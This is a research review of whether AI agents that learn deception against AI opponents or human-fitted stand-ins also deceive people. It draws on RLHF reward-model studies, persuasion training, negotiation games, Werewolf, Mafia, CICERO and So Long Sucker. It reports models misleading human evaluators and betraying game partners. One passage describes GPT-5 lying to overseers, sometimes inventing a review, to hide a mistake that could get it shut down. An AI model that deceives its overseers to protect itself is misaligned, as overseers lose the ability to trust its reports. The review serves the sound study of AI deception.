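The adversary trained against the fitted network kept about three quarters of its gain against real people. The adversary trained against the program kept only about a third of its gain against the fitted network, although the task and training method were the same. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test the second adversary on people, so the comparison is indirect.

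Even the fitted network did not perfectly predict how people would respond to the adversary. The new participants may have differed from the people whose choices it was trained on. The adversary may also have created situations that never arose in ordinary play, which the network would predict poorly. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest recording how people respond to the adversary, refitting the network to those records, and training the adversary again.

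Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, repeated two of the tasks with four language models, now several generations old, and trained a separate adversary for each. The share of choices going to the target option rose from 38% to 94% for Gemini-1.5, from 57% to 93% for GPT-4, from 62% to 95% for DeepSeek-V3, and from 30% to 68% for GPT-3.5. All but GPT-3.5 were much easier to steer than people had been, because they tended to stay with an option once it had rewarded them.

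The ranking was nearly reversed in the investment game. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so cautiously that they finished with more than their adversaries. GPT-3.5 kept investing despite low repayments, and its adversary earned 377 units, while the adversary that played people earned 273. A model can therefore be easier to deceive than people in one task and harder in another.

More recent work uses fitted models both to manipulate people and to detect manipulation. Researchers have modelled how people combine an AI's advice with its explanations, then altered the explanations to push people toward chosen decisions, often without anyone noticing anything odd. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues replaced the networks in this kind of experiment with tiny, interpretable ones and used them to build a method for detecting reward schedules that covertly steer people.

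### Stand-ins built from human judgments

Companies that train chatbots also use AI stand-ins for people, but for a different purpose. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a developer trains a *reward model* to predict which answers people will approve of, then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Its reward came from models fitted to human judgments. Another model wrote short programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests. This crude stand-in's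 results correlated with human evaluators' judgments at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between the evaluators themselves.

Wen and colleagues then gave people three minutes to judge the answer to each story question and ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their work more often. With a reward model fitted to judgments of this particular task, the share of wrong story answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, that share rose by 18.3 percentage points. People's overall error rate on the story questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

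Three researchers later reported serious faults in the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward models never saw the stories. The model in training saw stories cut so short that it could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions, so it could earn little reward except by sounding convincing. The researchers reran only one setting, with these faults fixed and a newer model, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with people.

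Their criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training from human feedback teaches models to mislead, but it weakens the finding relevant here less. Whatever the cause, Wen and colleagues' model learned to convince a stand-in built from human judgments, and its wrong answers then convinced more people, who had the story in front of them.

In later experiments, researchers trained stand-ins on changes in people's beliefs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used 56,283 conversations about 707 political issues to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how far each reply would move a person's belief. Training chatbots with these predictions as the reward could make them substantially more persuasive. As with Liu, Shen and colleagues' persuader, the reward did not depend on whether the claims were true.

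But training on human data doesn't guarantee a gain. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 people read texts on ten political issues and measured how their opinions changed. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of arguments, one of which had persuaded human readers more than the other, added only 0.03, which could easily be chance. Some of the differences within those pairs may have come from the readers rather than the arguments, in which case the model had little to learn from them.

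These cases support a distinction between stand-ins fitted to human behaviour and other AI opponents. If a stand-in accurately copies how people respond, some of the flaws a deceiver finds in it will be human flaws, and exploiting them can work on people. Another AI opponent's weaknesses may overlap with people's, as they did in Guo and colleagues' study, but only a test on people can show which ones do.

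A language model doesn't clearly belong in the first group just because it learned from human text. It learns a lot from that text about how people write and argue, but much less about what a particular person would do after hearing a lie. So deception learned against a reward model fitted to human approval seems more worrying for people than deception learned by playing Werewolf against Gemma. The exploits may be just as narrow, but the reward model was built to imitate people.

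### When the deceiver knows what it is talking to

A model may also treat people and AIs differently, even if the same lie would fool both. In one informal experiment, GPT-5 played an AI team leader whose mistake had caused a failure at work. Admitting the mistake could get it shut down, and its instructions made clear that the overseer would accept its report without checking. It deceived an AI overseer in 94% of runs and a human overseer in 56%.

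The experimenter then kept the AI overseer and changed only the director who told GPT-5 about the review. The director took no part in the review and would not read the report. GPT-5 deceived the overseer in 45 of 50 runs when the director was an AI and in 29 of 50 when the director was human. It seems to have responded more to whether a person was involved in the process than to who would read the lie.

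GPT-5 also lied differently to human and AI overseers. With a human, it left out its mistake or described the failure as something that had happened automatically. With an AI, about half of its lies went further, for instance by inventing a review. These results come from one model protecting its own position. Other models didn't allow a useful comparison, because newer ones too often recognized that they were in a test and an older one lied almost every time to both kinds of overseer.

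The experiment measured GPT-5's willingness to deceive, not whether its lies would have convinced anyone. But a model that behaves this way would practise making up facts with AIs and mostly leave facts out with people, so its success rate in training would measure tactics it seldom uses on people. A laboratory using an AI stand-in could reduce this problem by presenting the stand-in as a person, provided the model believes it.

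## Games of deception played against people

Agents that learned to bluff against copies of themselves have beaten people at poker and Stratego, but those agents didn't need to use language. In a handful of other trials, agents that use language bargained with people, lied to them and made alliances with them. Most of these trials recorded only who won, but an agent can win a game of deception without deceiving anyone, by moving its pieces well or just by following the rules. Few researchers measured how well the agent did in the deceiving role, and even fewer tested an untrained version on the same people.

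### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

The earliest trial used small networks that are now of historical interest, but it is still one of the clearest cases in which a gain against AI opponents did not carry over to people. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) used a game in which two players divided five to seven books, hats and balls by typing messages to each other. Each player had private values for the items, and the whole set was worth 10 points to each player. If they failed to agree, both scored zero.

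Lewis and colleagues first trained a network to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then had it practise by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of that imitator. They froze the partner because the agents' messages drifted away from human language when both sides kept learning. Two networks can understand each other without using English. Some versions of the agent also planned ahead using *rollouts*. Before speaking, the agent drafted ten replies, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the reply with the best expected result. The simulated partner was also a network trained on human conversations.

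The agents learned to feign interest in things they did not want, though nobody had programmed them to. In one conversation with a person, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and four books and a ball were worth nothing. The agent offered the ball and asked for everything else. When the person refused, the agent gave up the books, kept the hats and scored the maximum 10 points, while the person scored 6.

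The scores below are averages that count a failed negotiation as zero. The people believed that they were negotiating with other people.

| Agent | Score against the frozen imitator | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

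Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the imitator but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The agent with both improvements scored 2.9 points higher against the imitator but no higher against people. It outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2, only because their average had fallen from 5.8.

The agents had learned to repeat the same demand in new words every turn, and the imitator, a model trained on human conversations, eventually gave in. People often walked away without a deal, even though they lost points too. The agents also often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human conversations, messages that began this way usually came at the end, so the imitator rarely went on negotiating after one. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned this pattern. Human partners found the tactic frustrating.

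Those habits look like opponent-specific exploits, but the feigned interest may not have been one. In the deals that people accepted, the agent with both improvements averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitator. That average leaves out everyone who walked away, so it overstates how well the agent did. Still, false concessions could have worked well on people while the agent's stubbornness lost deals. Lewis and colleagues did not count how often the agents feigned interest or compare conversations with and without it, so their results can't separate its effect from that of the stubbornness.

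Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to the same game with GPT-3.5. Two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the conversations that had scored above average. They repeated this for ten rounds. They also varied how far the players' interests conflicted, using this reward:

reward = own points + λ × the other player's points

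Setting λ = 0 gives the original game, in which the players' interests partly conflict. With λ = 1 they are partners, and with λ = −1 one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

In the original game, training raised the model's score from 0.4 to 5.8 against copies of itself and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people, so about three quarters of the gain carried over to people. But the untrained model often invented items or submitted impossible proposals, and it reached a valid agreement with a person in only 13.3% of games, compared with 76.5% after training. Dividing the scores by these rates gives about 6.0 points per completed deal before training and 6.4 after, so nearly all of the improvement against people came from completing more deals.

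Liao and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different method. When they excluded failed negotiations, more rounds of training still correlated with higher scores in games between copies of the model (0.34), but not in games with people (−0.04). The model seems to have learned to strike better bargains only with itself. Fine-tuning on 300 human conversations, without any self-play, brought its score against people to 4.8 points, almost the same as after ten rounds of self-play.

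Self-play did not make this model more deceptive either. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 check games between copies of the model for messages that misstated the player's values, offered an impossible division or contradicted what the players had agreed. The share of such messages fell from 27% to 6%. The figure includes both lies and mistakes, and most of the fall was probably in mistakes. Nobody measured whether the remaining lies fooled the people who played.

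Strictly competitive training failed. At the end of a conversation, each player privately submits the items it will take, and the deal counts only if the two lists add up to the full set. The model learned to submit the items that the *other* player should take. Suppose there are three books, and the players agree that the model gets two and its partner gets one. If the partner is a copy of the model, the model submits one and the copy submits two, so the lists add up to three and the deal counts. If the partner is a person, both submit one, so the lists add up to two and both players score zero. In early tests with people, this model failed to reach agreement in about 95% of games, and ten rounds of training brought no real improvement against GPT-4.

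This habit is a convention among the copies that confuses everyone else, like the crewmates' silence in Among Us, and not a deception. An equilibrium policy would have been safe against any opponent in this version of the game, but Liao and colleagues trained the model to imitate its most successful conversations, which did not bring it close to such a policy. Because so few of the early games produced a valid deal, an odd strategy that happened to produce some could take over.

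### A trained werewolf among six people

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurement of how a trained deceiver performs against people. Its version of Werewolf has seven players: two werewolves, three villagers, a Seer, and a Doctor who protects one player each night.

On each turn, GPT-3.5 sorted the other players' statements into likely truths and likely lies, guessed everyone's role and proposed three different things to say or do. A much smaller network, the only part trained by reinforcement learning, then chose one. In every training game, the learning agent played four seats and players drawn from a pool played the other three. The pool held earlier versions of the agent, as well as language models instructed to play in a set style, such as a quiet follower or an aggressive accuser.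 No people took part in these games, and Xu and colleagues used no records of human games.

The test had 140 participants, divided into 20 teams of seven. Each team played 30 games: ten with the trained agent in one seat, ten with an untrained language-model agent in that seat, and ten with no AI. The participants knew which player was the AI. The agents played half of their games as a werewolf and half on the village side. Another 20 people each played ten games with six copies of the trained agent. Each percentage below comes from 100 games.

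| Player in the seventh seat | Werewolf, among six copies of the agent | Werewolf, among six people | Village side, among six copies | Village side, among six people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 61% | 54% | 25% | 29% |
| Trained agent | 70% | 67% | 30% | 36% |
| Person | 67% | 66% | 28% | 38% |

The trained agent won about as often as a person in either role, although everyone playing knew it was an AI and had ten games to study it. Training raised its win rate as a werewolf by 9 points when it played with copies of itself and by 13 points when it played with people, so there is no sign that the gain shrank against humans. But each result rests on only 100 games, and it is possible, though unlikely, that even the 13-point gain was due to chance.

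The agent's wins as a werewolf depended not only on its lies but also on its human teammate, the victims it helped to choose at night, and its votes by day. In games among copies of the agent, Xu and colleagues tested a version whose small network chose only the votes and night actions. It won 66% of its games as a werewolf, compared with 61% without the network and 70% when the network also chose what to say. So about half of the gain came from better speeches. On the village side, most of the gain came from better votes and night actions.

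The model that He and colleagues trained against Gemma gained nothing as the hidden side against an unfamiliar AI. Xu and colleagues' agent did better, possibly because of how it was built. Its small network could only pick among speeches that GPT-3.5 had written in ordinary English, so training could not lead it to strange wording that works on only one model. It also faced a mixture of playing styles from the start.

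Some of what the agent learned would help against any audience. The untrained werewolf sometimes gave itself away by saying aloud what it had just reasoned in private. It might also claim to be the Doctor one day and say the next day that it had no information about the night. Training reduced such blunders. The trained agent's bluffs could also rely on the rules of the game. In one example, it spoke last before a vote and nobody had claimed to be the Seer, so it claimed the role and accused an innocent player. The real Seer could not reply before the vote. That advantage comes from the speaking order, so it applies whether the listeners are people or programs.

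This agent therefore learned something about deceiving that also worked on people, though it may not have learned anything about how people think. An agent can choose the least incriminating of three speeches without knowing why a particular listener would find it convincing.

### Experts, imitation and a varied pool

*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a later Werewolf agent, starting from human play. The researchers collected 331 games from 17 experienced players, who also wrote down the reasons for their speeches, votes and night actions. A 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 learned to imitate these games, then played with and against a varied pool of AIs, including GPT-4o, Claude and several Llama and Qwen models. The researchers labelled single moves as good or bad and trained the model on those labels, instead of rewarding everything the winners had done.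 For instance, they usually labelled a speech as bad if the other players then voted the speaker out.

Fourteen people who had each played over 1,000 games then tested the model. In this version of the game, three werewolves face six players on the village side. The model controlled one whole team, and people made up the other. It won seven of ten games as the werewolves and five of ten as the village. Ten games are too few to measure its skill precisely, since a werewolf team with a true win rate anywhere from about 35% to 93% could plausibly win seven. Ye and colleagues did not put the imitation-only version through the same test, so the result doesn't show how much of the model's performance came from practice against AIs and how much from imitating the experts. In 30 further games with mixed tables of people and AIs, the model won 61.8% and the average person won 54%, but these figures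 combine play as werewolves and as villagers.

The people in these games also had to judge whether each other player was a human or an AI. They identified the trained model correctly 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing, and GPT-4o 76.6% of the time. They identified the imitation-only version correctly 53.0% of the time, so the human data accounts for nearly all of the trained model's ability to pass as human. Passing as human is a kind of deception, but not the kind that wins at Werewolf, since Xu and colleagues' agent did well as a werewolf without it.

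Ye and colleagues also compared training partners, using a smaller model and no human opponents. The table shows the percentage of games each version won, counting games played on either side. The rival agent used reinforcement learning to choose its moves and a language model to put them into words.

| Version of the model | Against the imitation-only version | Against GPT-4o | Against the rival agent |
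|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50 | 56 | 42 |
| Then trained on games against itself | 62 | 44 | 29 |
| Then trained in the varied pool | 52 | 63 | 45 |

The second version learned from games between copies of the imitation-only model. It became better at beating that model and worse at beating the others, as expected if it had learned exploits specific to that opponent. Training with the varied pool avoided this, but the pool included GPT-4o and the rival agent, so the third version had already met both. If each figure rests on about 100 games, as in Ye and colleagues' main tournament, a single drop of 12 points could be chance, but the second version's results dropped against both opponents. Testing the second version against people would have been useful.

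Learning only from records of people's games did not make Deep Wolf, an early Werewolf agent, a good deceiver. It chose its lines from about 100 sentences that people had typed. Shibata, Miki and Nakamura (2023), in *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding*, report that it won about as often as people did when playing an ordinary villager (56% compared with 55%), but less often when playing the werewolf (29% compared with 52%). This is weak evidence about current models, because Deep Wolf's training set held only 32 games and its successors write their own speeches.

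### Comparing the lies of people and AIs

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia, which is Werewolf under another name, with ten AI players and two mafiosi in each game. They compared these with 28 games played by people under similar rules. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript, without the players' roles, and guessed which two players were the mafia. At least one guess was right in 52.3% of the AI transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones. These results seem at first to show that the AIs deceived more effectively than people, which is what Kao and colleagues conclude.

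The 6.3-point gap in the detector's accuracy is too small to show that the AI mafiosi were harder to detect than the human ones. Kao and colleagues cut each game off after each day and counted every piece as a separate transcript, which turned 63 games into 198 transcripts. Even if the transcripts were independent, the gap would be smaller than its standard error of about 7 points. Random guessing was also slightly more accurate on the human games, because some had fewer players. The detector beat chance by 14.5 points on the AI games and by 18.3 on the human ones. On the fourth day the AI mafiosi were easier to find, though only 17 games lasted that long.

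More importantly, no person in this experiment heard an AI lie. The AI mafiosi only had to blend in with AI villagers, and an AI judged the transcripts. The two sets of transcripts are also very different, since the AI players wrote about 110 words per message and the people about 6. Kao and colleagues argue that length did not overwhelm the detector, because it did better when it saw more days of a game. But more days also bring more votes and deaths, which help reveal the mafia regardless of message length. GPT-4o had no special training for Mafia, so the experiment doesn't test learned deception. At most, it suggests that a model without such training can hide among AI players about as well as people can hide among other people.

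### Cicero's moves and Cicero's words

In 2022, Meta's Diplomacy agent CICERO played 40 games in an online league against people who did not know that one of the players was an AI. Meta reported that CICERO scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Many people took this as proof that an AI had mastered negotiation and deception.

Human behavior shaped CICERO's strategy as well as its dialogue. Its planner used self-play, but according to The Decoder, the training penalized it for straying too far from how people play. Meta (2022) explained that in a game that involves cooperation, an agent has to model what people will actually do, rather than what they would do if they were perfect copies of the agent.

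Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, later measured persuasion and broken promises separately from winning. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and several copies of CICERO, and told the people in advance that an AI was playing. Before each round of talks, the people entered the moves they planned, and the researchers read CICERO's plans from its internal records. A program then compared these plans with the messages and the final moves. It counted a *broken commitment* when a player promised a move and didn't make it, and a *persuasion* when a player made a suggested move they hadn't planned.

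CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. It filled 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance of winning. It was weaker at communicating than at choosing moves.

| Sender and receiver | Messages that broke a commitment | Attempts at persuasion that worked |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO to people | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| People to people | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| People to CICERO | 1.2% | 8.6% |
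| CICERO to CICERO | 0.57% | 7.0% |

People broke their word to each other about twice as often as CICERO broke its word to them. They were also about twice as persuasive as CICERO with human listeners, but the two were almost equally persuasive when the listener was CICERO.

Those listeners had grown suspicious, marking 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. Their suspicion was mostly misplaced. Among more than 2,000 messages between people, they correctly spotted only five lies. By the end of a game, even newcomers could usually tell which players were CICERO, and people admitted to lying to it more often than to each other (in 3.7% of all the messages they sent, compared with 0.6%). Some of CICERO's failure to persuade may therefore come from people's beliefs about AIs rather than flaws in its arguments.

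The figures for broken commitments are rough. When checked by hand, only about half of the messages that the program flagged broke a promise, and the program could not detect vaguer betrayals, such as agreeing to an alliance and then abandoning it. The persuasion figures are more reliable, since 81% of the flagged cases were genuine. CICERO's deception rate is also low partly because its designers wanted it to be honest, so the rate does not show what an agent would do if its training had rewarded lies.

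In another experiment, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of CICERO in which three of the seven copies could send messages and four could not. The three sometimes used ordinary language, sometimes only messages about moves, and sometimes random lines from old games. Compared with random lines, the most useful kind of message added 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the winner), a difference that could be due to chance. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, that CICERO says "things a Diplomacy player has said before". Since CICERO could win with messages that hardly mattered, its record against people is no evidence that it deceived them.

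### Gemini's alliance bank

The largest gap between AI and human targets comes from a project that used So Long Sucker, a board game designed in 1950 by John Nash and three other game theorists. Four players put chips on piles and capture the piles. Players need allies to survive but have to betray them to win.

The project page *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) describes 146 games that four language models played without people. Gemini 3 Flash won 9% of the shortest games and 70% of the longest. It offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank", promised to give them back, and then announced that the bank had closed. The project then opened the game to the public, with one person facing three AIs. People won 88.4% of the 605 games they completed, and Gemini 3 Flash's win rate fell to 3.7%. The project concludes that AI deception works on AIs but not yet on people.

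That would strongly support the view that learned deception exploits particular opponents, but the evidence is weak, partly because nobody had trained these models to play So Long Sucker. Gemini did not learn the alliance bank by practising against the other models, so its failure with people cannot show that such practice produces deception that works only on the opponents it was learned against.

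Gemini's drop in win rate from 70% to 3.7% is also weak evidence about Gemini. If people win 88.4% of the games, the three AIs at the table share the other 11.6%, or about 3.9% each, so any average AI would have finished near Gemini's figure. The drop mostly reflects how good people were at the game. Qwen3 32B won none of the longest games between AIs but won 9.4% against people, who seldom attacked it.

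The AIs also helped the human players by weakening each other. When an AI captured a pile, the victim was another AI 86% of the time. Two of its three opponents were AIs, so evenly spread captures would have hit them about 67% of the time. A person could wait while this happened and win without detecting any lies.

Only about a tenth of the sessions people started ended in a completed game. The project says people weren't quitting to avoid defeat, because the AIs had eliminated the person in just 0.7% of the abandoned games. This gives some support to that claim, but in 98% of the abandoned games nobody had been eliminated yet, and a player can be losing badly long before being eliminated. Nobody outside the project appears to have checked the records.

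The project counted telltale phrases but did not measure whether anyone believed the AIs. The most common phrase was "as promised", which an honest player might also say. The phrase "alliance bank" appeared 23 times when Gemini played against weaker models, never in 16 games among four copies of Gemini, and only 7 times in 607 games with people. The alliance bank, Gemini's best trick, was hardly tried on people, so these results don't show that it fails on them.
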